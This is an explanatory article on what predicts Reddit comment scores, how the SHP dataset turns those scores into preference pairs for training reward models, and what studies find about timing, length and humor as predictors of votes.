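# Humor and entertainment value as predictors of Reddit comment scores

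## How Reddit scores comments and how scores become training data

Reddit is a collection of discussion forums, called subreddits, where people post questions, links and stories and others comment. Lu (2026), in *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, puts its audience at about 121 million people a day. Readers can vote any comment up or down, and the votes help determine which comments later readers see first. AI researchers also train language models on these votes because they are plentiful, free to collect, and look like human judgments of answers. How well this works depends on which qualities people reward with their votes.

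Suppose someone writes to an advice forum: "A co-worker keeps eating my lunch from the office fridge. What can I do?" One reply is "Label the box 'Kevin's biopsy'." Another suggests noting the dates, asking HR to send a general reminder instead of accusing anyone, and keeping lunch in an insulated bag at the desk until the thefts stop. A day later, the joke has a score of 310 and the advice has 120. These scores don't show why the joke did better. Perhaps most voters wanted a laugh, and a few may have thought the label was the better plan. It is also possible that far more people saw the joke than the advice, or that its high score attracted more votes.

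### Votes, scores and sorting

A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and it doesn't record why people voted. Under Reddit's etiquette guide, the Reddiquette, people should upvote what contributes to the discussion and not downvote something merely because they dislike it. But the guide is voluntary, and Lu notes that Redditors often describe voting to show that they like or agree with a comment.

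Lu asked people why they voted as they did. In the experiment, 180 participants saw a Reddit-like page with a question about a family conflict and one of four versions of a reply, which they could upvote or downvote. Of the 147 who upvoted it, 56 said their main reason was that they agreed with the advice, 47 that they thought it valuable and 39 that they liked it. Only two chose a reason related to seeing more such advice or making it more visible. One upvoter called the reply "comforting but not that helpful". So even though the reply was earnest, fewer than a third of upvoters chose its value as their main reason. The experiment used a single scenario, allowed only one main reason and included no jokes, so it doesn't measure how people vote on humor.

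Reddit's "top" order sorts comments by score. *New best comment sorting system*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that under this order readers see the early comments first, those comments have the longest time to gather votes, and a good late comment can sit near the bottom, where few people scroll. In 2009 Reddit introduced another order, "best", to correct for this. It treats the votes so far as an opinion poll and estimates what share of upvotes a comment would get if everybody voted. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes the cartoonist Randall Munroe's explanation, in which a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can rank above one with 40 and 20, while a comment with a single upvote stays low because there is too little data. This ranking follows from the Wilson interval, a standard formula for polls of this kind. At 95% confidence, the lower end of the estimated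 upvote share is 0.62 for the first comment, 0.54 for the second and 0.21 for the third.

The "Best" sort gives a late comment a better chance, but people still have to see the comment before they can vote on it. According to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments of a thread by default, so one early downvote could hide a comment in a large thread. Position also matters among visible items. *Consumers and Curators* (2017), which tracked how people browse Reddit, found that they were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. That figure is for posts, and comments may differ.

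For example, if 1,000 people read the lunch joke and 31% upvote it, while 300 people read the advice and 40% upvote it, then with no downvotes the joke scores 310 and the advice scores 120, even though people who read the advice were more likely to upvote it.

Length of exposure is only part of the early comment's advantage. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of mental health forums on Reddit, simulated voters who arrive at an even rate and pick at random among the comments already there. In such a world early comments would still do better, simply from having been around longer. The real first 30% of comments did better than that. (How strongly timing predicts scores, next to other features, is a separate question.)

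Herding, the tendency to vote as others have voted, may explain the remainder. *Good Question!* (2026) cites a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on a social news site, in which a single positive vote raised a comment's final rating by 25%. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) models position bias and herding separately for question-and-answer communities. In its model, an answer is less likely to get a positive vote the further down the page it appears, and more likely to get one when earlier votes lean positive. A few lucky votes can therefore move an answer up the page, where it gets more votes.

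### From scores to preference pairs

Developers usually teach a language model what people prefer with preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same post and a label for the one people liked better. Companies normally pay annotators to compare the replies, but Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) takes its labels from Reddit scores. Its Hugging Face documentation, *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, describes about 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits where people ask questions or want advice. AskEngineers supplies the most, nearly 63,000, and the cooking and baking subreddits together supply about 98,000. Others cover law, medicine, history and philosophy. About 33,000 pairs come from AskScienceFiction, where people ask about fictional worlds.

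Kawin Ethayarajh and the other creators of SHP knew that early comments have an advantage, and built the dataset around a rule to deal with it. One reply counts as preferred to another only if its author posted it later and it still scored higher. If the earlier reply has the higher score, the cause might just be exposure, so the pair stays out. (One line in the documentation's list of filters puts the timing the wrong way round. The introduction and the data fields make clear that the winner is the later comment.)

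In the lunch example, the question is posted at 9:00, the advice at 9:10 and the joke at 9:40. The advice ends with a score of 120 and the joke with 310. SHP records a pair with the joke as the preferred reply because it scored higher despite having 30 minutes less to collect votes. If the joke had been posted at 9:02 and the advice at 9:25, with the same final scores, SHP would not record a pair, because the higher-scoring joke would also have had more time to collect votes.

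The rule sets no minimum time between the two comments. In a sample pair from the documentation, a cook who has been taking raspberries apart with tweezers wants a faster way. One reply proposes an enzyme that breaks down the tissue. The other discusses how raspberry stains fade and hopes someone gets nice photos of her dress first. In the copy of the documentation on DagsHub, the practical reply scored higher in this pair, 340 to 166, and was posted two seconds later. That gap is too short to have given either comment a meaningful head start.

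As a side effect, the rule should tilt SHP's pairs somewhat toward substance over jokes, compared with raw scores. Leaving aside exact ties in time, the first reply under a post can appear in SHP only as the losing comment, because no other reply came before it. Because a quip takes seconds to type and a careful paragraph takes minutes, the rule probably discards many cases in which a fast joke beat a slower answer and keeps the cases in which the answer overtook the joke.

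The rule does not correct for what happens after posting. If the 9:40 joke gets a few quick upvotes, the "best" sort can place it above the advice, and most of the day's readers will then see it first, with a high score beside it. The joke meets the rule's requirement, since it was posted later and scored higher, but part of its lead still comes from visibility.

The dataset's creators write on its Hugging Face page that the labels are meant to reflect how helpful one reply is relative to another, and that they chose subreddits where they expected people to value replies for helpfulness. They warn that the preferred reply is not necessarily the more factual one, and that public scores influence voters, so independent votes might have produced different labels. They also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries, but they do not mention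 jokes.

The creators also limited the data to text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10, and to comments with at least one upvote from a reader. They dropped comments by moderators and by the person who asked the question, who knows best whether an answer helped. To find posts, they started with the 1,000 highest-scoring ones in each subreddit and searched for similar posts, so the pairs lean toward popular threads.

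A later version, *SHP-2*, is more than twelve times as large, with 4.8 million pairs from 129 subject areas. It covers many more subreddits and adds Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with stricter moderation than Reddit. The timing rule is the same, but the creators also included Stack Exchange comments with negative scores because they reasoned that voters there mostly punish wrong answers rather than abuse.

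SHP dates from early 2023, and researchers were still training and testing on it in late 2026, but they describe it differently. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) gives the rule correctly and points out that the labels come from collective votes, not from designated annotators. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) leaves out the timing and treats the higher-scoring reply as the preferred one. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, call the pairs human-annotated. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the preferred reply as the one that Reddit users annotated as more helpful. Reddit users voted on the replies but did not annotate them for helpfulness, and in Lu's experiment a vote meant "I agree" more often than "this is valuable".

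The difference may matter in practice. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared several sources of human preferences as training data, testing the resulting models on Anthropic's collection of conversations with an AI assistant. In every model family, models trained on SHP performed worse than before training, while HelpSteer3, another human source, produced steady gains. Restricting SHP by topic or filtering it by score did not close the gap. The paper attributes the failure to labels inferred from scores, the difference in style between forum comments and an assistant's replies, and erratic output lengths. It did not test for humor, and the mismatch in style could explain much of the result.

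### From pairs to a reward

A reward model is a language model adapted to produce a number instead of text. Given a post and a reply, it produces a reward for the reply, which should be higher for replies like the preferred ones in the training pairs. Developers then use the reward to train a second language model, the policy, to write replies that earn a high reward.

The link between rewards and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $x$ for the post, $y^+$ for the preferred reply, $y^-$ for the other one, and $r$ for the reward. As Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, set it out, the probability that people prefer $y^+$ is

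$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the two rewards counts. If they are equal the probability is one half, and adding ten to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

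Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the lunch advice 1.5 and the joke 0.5, and then trains on the pair in which the joke won. The joke's reward minus the advice's is −1, so the model gives the recorded outcome a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training then raises the joke's reward and lowers the advice's. If the two rewards eventually swap, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31, which is an improvement as measured by the loss formula.

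Some of the 2026 papers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the policy itself on the pairs with the same loss. The reward is a multiple of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more probable the reply $y$ is under the policy $\pi$ than under the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The loss doesn't account for why a reply won, so the joke's win has the same effect on training whether voters found it funny, thought it was good advice or merely saw it first. A reward model can lower the loss by learning any feature of the text that tends to go with winning, such as correctness, brevity or a punchline, and which of these it actually learns has to be tested. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes more generally that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, taste and other qualities into a single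 number.

The loss also doesn't account for the margin of victory, so a win by 310 to 120 counts as much as a win by 121 to 120. SHP's Hugging Face page suggests training only on pairs where the winner has, say, at least twice the loser's score, since those preferences are stronger and easier to predict. This filter would remove near-ties but keep the lunch joke, which scored 2.6 times as high as the losing comment.

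## What predicts a comment's score, from timing to length

A reward model can learn any feature of a reply that tends to go with winning, so it helps to know which features go with high scores on Reddit. Since about 2015, researchers have studied this by training models to predict a comment's score from its timing, author, number of replies and wording. A feature that improves the predictions carries information about the score, but it isn't necessarily the reason people voted.

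Most comments get hardly any votes, which makes prediction harder. In *Talking to the crowd*, Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015) collected threads from six subreddits and found that slightly more than half of all comments had a score of exactly one, the score every Reddit comment starts with, and another 5% scored lower. A model that predicted a score of one for every comment would be right more than half the time but wouldn't identify the comments people like, so researchers mostly test whether a model can find the few that do well.

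### Timing, reputation and wording

Jaech and colleagues wanted to see how much wording matters when topic and timing are nearly equal. They took lists of ten comments that people had posted one after another in the same thread, and trained a model to rank each list by final score. Their main measure was how often the model's first choice really had the highest score of the ten. Averaged over the six subreddits, random guessing was right 17.5% of the time. (It beats one in ten because comments often tie for first place.)

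A model using only a comment's timing and its place in the tree of replies was right 24.9% of the time. Adding the author's reputation and many measures of the text raised this to 26.6%. The gain was largest in Fitness, from 22.1% to 27.3%, but the extra features made the model worse in AskMen and WorldNews. Timing and position improved the predictions more than wording did, even though all ten comments came from the same short part of a discussion. Timing probably matters more over a whole thread, where the gaps in time are much larger.

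Reputation was a weak guide to which comment would score highest. The researchers gave each author a k-index, modeled on the h-index for scientists: an author with 20 comments that each scored at least 20 has a k-index of 20. The participant with the highest k-index wrote the top comment in 9.3% of AskScience discussions and in 0.3% to 3.9% of discussions in the other five subreddits. Most Redditors are anonymous, so readers may not recognize their names.

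Two groups of text features helped predict scores in four of the six subreddits. One, which the researchers called informativeness, included word counts, links, names and phrases that hadn't yet come up. The other measured how closely a comment's topic matched the post and the comment it answered. Features for mood, such as politeness and profanity, helped in some subreddits and hurt in others. The study had no feature for humor.

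Jaech and colleagues also tried easier versions of the task, in which guessing would be right half the time. Their model distinguished comments with positive scores from those with negative scores 79.6% of the time on average, but high scores from middling ones only 61.7% of the time. Wording, as they measured it, was much better for identifying comments people dislike than for separating a very popular comment from a decent one. They suggest that very high scores may depend largely on timing. Their word lists may also have missed whatever makes a comment stand out, such as a good joke.

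### Sentiment, relevance and a suspicious zero

Horne, Adalı and Sikdar (2017), in *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, used 582,000 comments from 11 subreddits over six months of 2013, excluding posts with fewer than five comments. They predicted each comment's score with a linear model and ranked the comments under each post by predicted score. With timing and sentiment features, the top-ranked comment was the one that actually scored highest in 58% of threads, averaged over the subreddits, ranging from 25% in AskReddit to 72% in worldpolitics. Timing with features of content and structure, such as readability, slang and word count, reached 51%, and timing with relevance reached 47%. Using all the features together reached 52%, less than timing and sentiment alone.

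The "sentiment" group includes positive and negative words, words that sound analytic, confident or tentative, verb tense, and an estimate of how subjective the comment is. Some communities favored emotional comments and others clearly avoided them, so the result doesn't mean that cheerful comments score higher.

Horne and colleagues say that their models did two to three times as well as the earlier ones in askscience and worldnews. The comparison is not quite fair because the tasks differ. Jaech and colleagues' model chose among ten comments with similar timing, while Horne and colleagues' models chose among all the comments under a post. Some posts had only five comments, so a random pick would be right a fifth of the time.

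Their result on timing needs more caution. A model that used only the time between post and comment had a precision of 0.0 for both the top comment and the top three in all 11 subreddits, and they conclude that timeliness alone doesn't guarantee a high score. But random guesses would sometimes be right, and in a thread of five comments, the model's top three and the real top three must share at least one comment. The zero for the top three can't be correct unless the test data contained no such thread. These zeros are poor evidence for the conclusion, though it is still plausible because timing and position alone failed in three of the four lists in the 2015 study.

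Horne and colleagues compared comments in the top tenth by score with those in the bottom half. In most subreddits the high-scoring comments came earlier than the low-scoring ones, as expected, since earlier comments are visible for longer. In AskReddit, science, news and 4chan they came later. They point out that an AskReddit post can stay on Reddit's front page for a day and bring in several waves of readers. Another possible reason is that late comments appear mostly in big, popular threads, where scores are generally higher.

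Relevance was the only feature related to score in the same direction everywhere, with comments scoring higher when their vocabulary was closer to the post's. This is some evidence that voters consider whether a reply is on topic, although jokes can be on topic too.

The study discusses humor only once. In the expert communities, high-scoring comments used fewer of the community's most common words, and Horne and colleagues suggest that the low-scoring ones may contain old memes and jokes. They didn't label any jokes, and they offer another explanation, that new information tends to need rarer words. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018), a survey of research on the site, nevertheless lists the point about old memes among the study's claims.

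### Replies, and why a model can underrate a joke

A comment's replies also help predict its score. Zayats and Ostendorf (2017) measured how much in *Conversation Modeling on Reddit using a Graph-Structured LSTM*, using about four million comments from AskWomen, AskMen and Politics. They divided scores into eight levels, starting with level 0 for comments below one point. Each level after that takes roughly the lower half of the remaining comments, so level 7 contains only the few with the highest scores.

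Their model is a neural network that follows the shape of the discussion. One pass runs from the post down through the replies and gives each comment a summary of what came before it. Another runs upward from the replies and summarizes what came after. The model also gets each comment's time, its depth in the thread, its number of replies and the size of the branch beneath it. It therefore works in hindsight, because nobody knows the final number of replies when a comment first appears.

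A version of this model that doesn't use the comments' text would learn that, across Reddit, early comments with many replies tend to have high scores and comments with few replies tend to have low ones. In the lunch thread, the advice might get 25 replies from people who want to argue about HR or recommend a lunch bag. The joke about Kevin's biopsy might get only two, because most people laugh, upvote it and scroll on without much to add. With only those two replies to go on, the model would predict a low score for the joke, which has 310 points.

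Zayats and Ostendorf expected underprediction, where the predicted score is too low, for clever or funny remarks that end a branch of the discussion. They expected overprediction for controversial comments, which can draw a long argument and plenty of downvotes. The text should help with both errors. If only a few people reply but they write "LOL", they probably enjoyed the comment, and if the replies are angry, a large number of them is no longer a good sign.

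Adding the text helped a little. The researchers measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a model finds most of the comments above a given level and wrongly flags few others. Averaged over the levels, the score rose from 54.6 to 56.4 in AskWomen, from 52.1 to 54.8 in AskMen and from 47.9 to 50.4 in Politics. Part of the gain came from the replies. A version that used the comment and the text before it, but nothing after it, scored 55.0 in AskWomen, 53.3 in AskMen and 49.9 in Politics.

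Zayats and Ostendorf's evidence on humor comes from word lists and a handful of comments that they inspected. Among the words that the model associated with replies to well-liked comments in Politics, they noticed "LOL" and "hilarious", along with expressions of agreement and swearing, though they describe the lists as noisy. They didn't count the jokes in their data or measure how often the model underrated them, so none of the numbers above is specific to jokes.

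The best example is a level 7 comment in Politics, written in the voice of a Titanic passenger whose side of the ship is 500 feet up and who therefore doubts the liberals' warnings about sinking. The versions of the model without text or without the replies put it at level 0. The full model predicted the level correctly, and the researchers credit replies that mentioned a "nice joke" and an "accurate analogy". Two other quips, one about chickenhawks and one comparing statistics to a drunk's lamppost, reached level 6, but every version of the model put them at level 0 because the replies contained no such hints.

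Some of the statistics fit the explanation without confirming it. The full model improved mostly on comments with few direct replies, where punchlines should be. But this group also includes early comments that start a long chain with one reply at each step, and the study doesn't separate the two. The researchers also removed comments that a simpler program predicted would score poorly, and this step caused 15% to 40% of the underpredictions. In Politics, using the text corrected scores that were too high more than scores that were too low. Medvedev and colleagues write in their survey that jokes and funny comments were "mostly underpredicted", which is a stronger claim than the study supports.

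The model also handled text poorly by later standards. It represented a comment as the average of its words, which discarded their order, and most punchlines depend on order. Zayats and Ostendorf acknowledge that witty analogies rely on knowledge of the world that models of the time lacked. The small gain from text may therefore be due more to the limits of 2017 models than to wording having little effect on scores.

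### Which posts do well

In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) tried to get closer to identifying causes. Their study is much larger, with 11 million posts from 100 subreddits between May and September 2020, but it covers posts rather than comments. Posts compete for attention on a front page and often contain requests, while comments are responses, so the results may not apply to comments.

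A post counted as high-scoring if it was in the top quarter for its subreddit and month. Each high-scoring post was compared with three from the bottom half in the same subreddit on the same day, for about 813,000 posts in all. The analysis adjusted for the author's earlier scores, posting rate, removed posts and account age, and for the day and hour. The idea is that if two authors with similar records post in the same place under similar conditions, the remaining differences in score may come from how they write.

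Clear writing had one of the largest effects. A post that was one standard deviation easier to read had 1.40 times the odds of a high score. In a sample with one high-scoring post in four, this would raise a typical post's chance from 25% to about 32%. A one standard deviation increase in the share of sentences that were questions multiplied the odds by 0.71, which would lower the chance to about 19%. Posts that invited broad discussion did better than narrow requests for help, with 1.43 times the odds of a high score per standard deviation.

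The effects of tone were small. Toxic language lowered the odds by about 5%, hedging words such as "maybe" by 3%, and general informality by 2%. Positive emotion words raised them by 4%, while an overall measure of positive and negative sentiment had no significant effect. By contrast, sentiment was the strongest group of predictors in the 2017 study, but that group was much broader and the study compared comments with each other.

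Goyal and colleagues mention that communities may reward entertaining posts over informative ones, but they had no feature for humor and didn't test this. Their models used the text features to predict high scores. When trained on one subreddit at a time, the models did especially badly in some subreddits full of memes and images. The researchers suspect that much of what people vote for there isn't in the text.

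The result on questions may still matter for SHP. If voters prefer broad prompts to narrow requests for help, as Goyal and colleagues found, then SHP's skew toward popular posts would give it more threads where people chat about a topic and fewer where someone needs a specific answer. This is only a guess, because the SHP subreddits differ from the 100 in the study.

### Do voters favor short comments?

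Studies of Reddit comment scores provide little evidence on whether short comments do better, as people often assume. Jaech and colleagues grouped word counts with links and names. Horne and colleagues included word count among more than two dozen content features. Zayats and Ostendorf cut comments off after 100 words, which shortened 11% to 14% of them. The gains reported in these studies don't show the effect of length by itself.

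The most direct evidence in favor of short comments comes from *Thanks for the gold, kind stranger!* (Hagen, 2021), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. Hagen studied gilding, a kind of paid upvote that gave a comment a silver, gold or platinum award. Of 112 million comments from November and December 2018, about one in 969 received an award. Hagen compared these with an equal number of random ungilded comments and trained a logistic regression on features such as length, timing, subreddit and the author's average score. Given one gilded and one ungilded comment, the model would rate the gilded one higher about 73% of the time (AUC 0.73).

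Length was among the influential features, and shorter was better. The model had two versions of it: the number of characters, with a weight of −0.00193, and the number of characters above the subreddit's average, with a weight of −0.00318. Within one subreddit, an extra character adds one to both. Taken at face value, 100 extra characters therefore change the odds of an award by a factor of

$$e^{-100 \times (0.00193 + 0.00318)} = e^{-0.511} \approx 0.60$$

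or a reduction of about 40%.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Hagen judges the importance of features by the size of their weights, but some weights are per character, some per millisecond and some for a yes-or-no feature, so their sizes aren't comparable. The ordinary comments came from all over Reddit, including threads that hardly anyone read. The result also may not apply to scores, because an award needs only one reader who is willing to pay, although gilded comments did have an average score of 659, compared with seven for comments overall.

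The thesis also contains contrary evidence. AskHistorians gave out awards at about four times Reddit's average rate, and WritingPrompts at about three times. Hagen says both require a minimum length. The ten most gilded comments were mostly either fairly long or very short, a pattern that a regression with a single slope for length can't represent. Hagen suggests that readers like short, witty remarks, and that funny comments may be short while informative ones are long. That could explain the pattern, but the thesis doesn't test it because Hagen used no information about what the comments said.

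*WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models trained on forum votes, found that longer replies on Stack Exchange tend to get more upvotes. It suggests that longer replies usually take more effort and may be better for that reason. The correlation isn't adjusted for timing or topic, but it still makes it unlikely that online voters generally prefer short replies. Reddit may differ, though, because people go to Stack Exchange for answers.

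The SHP documentation on Hugging Face gives a maximum length of about 10,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) but no average for preferred and rejected comments. It advises developers to keep each training example under 512 tokens by shortening the post, but never the comments, and to skip any example that is still too long. Developers who follow this advice will lose some of the longest and probably most thorough comments before training begins.

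*Data Checklist* (2024) tested how much length helps a model predict which comment won in SHP, by comparing predictions made with and without that information. For example, if a model gives the winning comment a probability of 0.5 with no information and 0.6 when given which comment is longer and by how much, then length has supplied about 0.26 bits. The difference in length did carry usable information in SHP, some of which wasn't available from anything else in the pair. When the researchers removed the difference by repeating the shorter comment until it was as long as the other, the remaining text still carried usable information. Length is therefore part of what separates winners from losers in SHP, but far from all of it. This kind of measure doesn't show whether longer or shorter comments do better, or whether that varies between subreddits.

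### Separating brevity from humor

One pair from SHP shows why even a clear preference for short comments would be hard to interpret. Somebody asks academics about their hobbies. One 21-word reply lists cycling, hiking, drawing, photography and fashion, and mentions a first 100-kilometer ride. The other, at nine words, reads "Climbing, pottery, knitting, alcohol. Not necessarily in that order." SHP labels the second as preferred. It is both shorter and the one with a joke, so a taste for brevity would explain the preference as well as a taste for humor would.

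*JudgeProfile* (2026) collected judgments of this pair from seven people and 21 language models. Five of the seven people preferred the longer reply, contrary to the Reddit label. Of the models, 17 rated the second reply more concise and 15 rated it funnier, while none rated the first funnier. Three people found the first reply funnier, three chose the second, and one chose neither. Researchers who want to separate jokes from other short comments therefore have to decide whose judgment determines what counts as a joke.

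The following invented numbers show how the two can become confused. They describe 200 comments, half of them short and half of them long.

| | Jokes | Other comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 comments, average score 60 | 60 comments, average score 5 | 100 comments, average score 27 |
| Long | 10 comments, average score 60 | 90 comments, average score 10 | 100 comments, average score 15 |

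Short comments average 27 points overall and long ones 15, as the last column shows, but only because 40% of the short comments are jokes, compared with 10% of the long ones. Jokes average 60 points at either length, and among the other comments, the short ones score lower. A model that is given each comment's length but can't recognize jokes will learn to predict higher scores for short comments. An author who followed that pattern and cut a careful answer down to one line would end up with a short comment that isn't a joke, and those average five points.

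Real data may differ from the table, but jokes on Reddit tend to be short. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) collected 383,786 texts from the subreddit r/Jokes. They averaged 147 characters, and only about 13% had 200 or more. In a mixed thread, a model could use length as a rough substitute for humor without interpreting the joke.

The same study also reduces this problem by grouping the r/Jokes texts by length (in steps of 100 characters), format (story, one-liner or riddle) and topic. Within each group, it compares the highest-scoring quarter with the lowest-scoring quarter. A 120-character joke is compared with other jokes of about the same length, so brevity can't explain much of the difference in their scores. Since nearly everything on r/Jokes is meant to be funny, the comparison shows which jokes people like, not whether jokes outscore serious replies.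 To test that, one could apply the same matching to ordinary question threads and compare jokes with serious replies of equal length. Testing the guess about wit in the Leiden thesis would have required a similar comparison.

### From prediction to cause

Features that predict scores well may not show how to write a higher-scoring comment. The number of replies is a good predictor in Zayats and Ostendorf's study, but a comment near the top of the page gets more replies and more votes because more people see it. Asking friends to reply to a comment wouldn't necessarily make anyone else like it. The commenter's average score had the largest weight in Hagen's model, but some commenters may have higher averages because they write better comments, or just because they spend their time in busy threads.

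Low accuracy in predicting scores also doesn't show that wording is unimportant, since a model may interpret text poorly. In 2015, the model of Jaech and colleagues could tell which of two comments had scored higher 59.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. According to SHP's documentation, a language model trained on that dataset in 2023 picked the preferred comment in 72% to 73% of test pairs. The datasets are too different for an exact comparison, partly because SHP leaves out comments that nobody upvoted, but much of the improvement probably comes from better interpretation of the text.

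Goyal and colleagues went further than the other studies by comparing posts with similar authors and conditions, but they still had to assume that no factor they left out affected both the writing and the score. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption. They estimate that an omitted factor would have to be stronger than any they measured to cancel out the main effects. Pictures attached to posts, which they had no data on, could be such a factor in some subreddits.

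A better way to find causes is to keep the content the same and change something else. Medvedev and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec that did this with images. People had submitted each image to Reddit about eight times on average, with different titles, at different times and in different communities, and a later submission could do better than the original. Another study in their survey found that Reddit users had overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone posted them, so something other than the links' content must have made the difference.

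The equivalent for comments would be to post the same lunch advice at the same point in many similar threads, and to add the line about Kevin's biopsy in a random half of them.

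## Jokes, puns, sarcasm and snark as predictors of votes

Adding the line about Kevin's biopsy to a random half of the replies would test only one joke, and voters may respond differently to other kinds of humor. The table illustrates the differences with four invented replies to the person whose co-worker keeps eating their lunch.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | A remark that breaks an expectation to get a laugh | "Label the box 'Kevin's biopsy'." |
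| Pun | A joke that depends on a double meaning or on words that sound alike | "Call the police. That's grand theft avocado." |
| Sarcasm | Saying the opposite of what one means, usually to criticize | "How thoughtful of him to make sure your food never goes to waste." |
| Snark | A short, mocking or dismissive remark meant to amuse onlookers | "Imagine needing the internet to solve a sandwich." |

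These kinds of humor overlap, and snark is often sarcastic. The sarcastic reply here mocks the thief, so the person who asked may well enjoy it, while the snarky reply mocks that person to amuse everyone else. A funny reply can also be useful, since a label like that might keep a thief away.

### How researchers detect humor

Researchers label humor by reading the texts themselves, by training a classifier on examples, or by asking a large language model.

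People often disagree about what kind of humor they are reading. In *What Makes Programmers Laugh?*, by Kuutila, Rantala and colleagues (2024), two of the researchers sorted 800 posts from the subreddit r/ProgrammerHumor by three old theories of why people laugh. Superiority theory says we laugh at people we look down on, incongruity theory says we laugh at things that don't fit together, and relief theory says laughter releases tension. The two researchers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.54 for images and 0.44 for text. Small changes in wording could move a post from one theory to another. For example, a joke mocking a badly written bug report would move from superiority to relief if the programmer admitted to having written the report.

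A classifier can score well because its test is easy. Weller and Seppi (2019), in *Humor Detection*, trained one that distinguished puns from ordinary sentences 93% of the time and short jokes 98.6% of the time. But the ordinary sentences came from the news, so the classifier may have succeeded partly by recognizing news writing. In the lunch thread, it would have to distinguish jokes about sandwiches from equally informal advice about sandwiches.

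Language models can take context into account, but they make mistakes. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe the qualities of popular comments in keywords. (Some of the same researchers carried out the study of 11 million posts.) Two people checked 160 of the comments and found that, on average, 77% of the keywords applied. The paper doesn't report a separate figure for humor.

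Sarcasm is especially hard to detect because writers mean the opposite of what they write. Some Redditors mark it with "/s", but many don't. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to make comments more or less humorous, sarcastic and so on, then tested whether its classifiers detected the change. The classifiers agreed with the intended direction 76% of the time for humor but only 64% for sarcasm, where random guessing would agree 50% of the time. GPT-4o agreed 87% of the time for humor and 84% for sarcasm, so most of the rewrites had probably worked and the classifiers had missed the difference.

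Definitions vary too, even within one study. Park and colleagues told their annotators that sarcasm isn't supposed to be offensive, but the top of their sarcasm scale is "extreme ridicule or mockery". A result about sarcasm may therefore be partly about snark.

### Do votes measure how funny a joke is?

Votes should be most likely to reflect funniness in communities where everyone is trying to be funny, but the studies of such communities all cover posts rather than comments.

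Weller and Seppi collected almost 16,000 posts from r/Jokes in March and April 2019, with scores from 0 to 136,354. They counted a joke as funny if it scored about 200 or more, which about 13% did. One of their examples, a pun about a man who dreams he is a muffler and wakes up exhausted, scored 276. Another scored 28,315. In that one, a man asks his niece for a newspaper, she tells him to use her phone instead, and he kills a spider with it. Both count as funny, although the spider joke scored about a hundred times as high.

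Weller and Seppi's model distinguished jokes labeled funny by Reddit votes from the others with 72.4% accuracy, on a test set with equal numbers of each. Its accuracy was 69.2% with only the punchline and 66.1% with only the setup. They also asked 199 paid raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk whether the jokes were humorous. The result, 66.3%, is listed in the paper's table as the accuracy of the majority answer against the Reddit labels, but described in the text as the share of jokes that people found humorous. If it is accuracy, the raters agreed with the votes more often than chance would predict but disagreed on about a third of the jokes. Weller and Seppi suggest that their model learned the particular taste of r/Jokes. Some of the disagreement may also come from good jokes that hardly anyone saw, which end up labeled "not funny".

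*What's Brown and Sticky?*, a study of dad jokes, compares votes with ratings more directly. Dad jokes are clean, good-natured and mostly wordplay, so this is also the closest thing to a study of puns. The researchers tried to predict the upvotes of more than 32,000 jokes from r/dadjokes using their wording and topics. Their model explained 4.02% of the variance in upvotes for jokes that weren't in its training data. When 621 adults rated 501 of the jokes for funniness, wording and topic explained 28.2% of the variance in their ratings.

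The same sort of information was about seven times as good at predicting ratings as votes. A rating depends mainly on the joke and the person reading it, while a score also depends on timing, visibility and whether readers had heard the joke before. The real difference may be smaller, because the researchers chose the 501 jokes to cover a wide range of features, which can make those features look more predictive.

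Kuutila and colleagues also found votes hard to predict. They collected 139,718 posts made on r/ProgrammerHumor from 2014 to 2022 and used software to read the text in the images. Their best model used the individual words in each post and explained 10% of the variance in scores. A model using topic, length, time of posting and whether the post was an image explained 8.1%. On the 800 posts that people had labeled, the labels, including theory of humor, explained 3.3%.

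Even the 10% doesn't all come from humor. Many of the words associated with high scores were cartoonists' signatures or the names of popular Twitter accounts. Some of the words associated with low scores came from reposts, such as a screenshot of a meaningless test message that Airbnb had apparently sent to its users. A few early copies of such posts scored well and many later ones scored zero, probably because many readers had already seen the joke.

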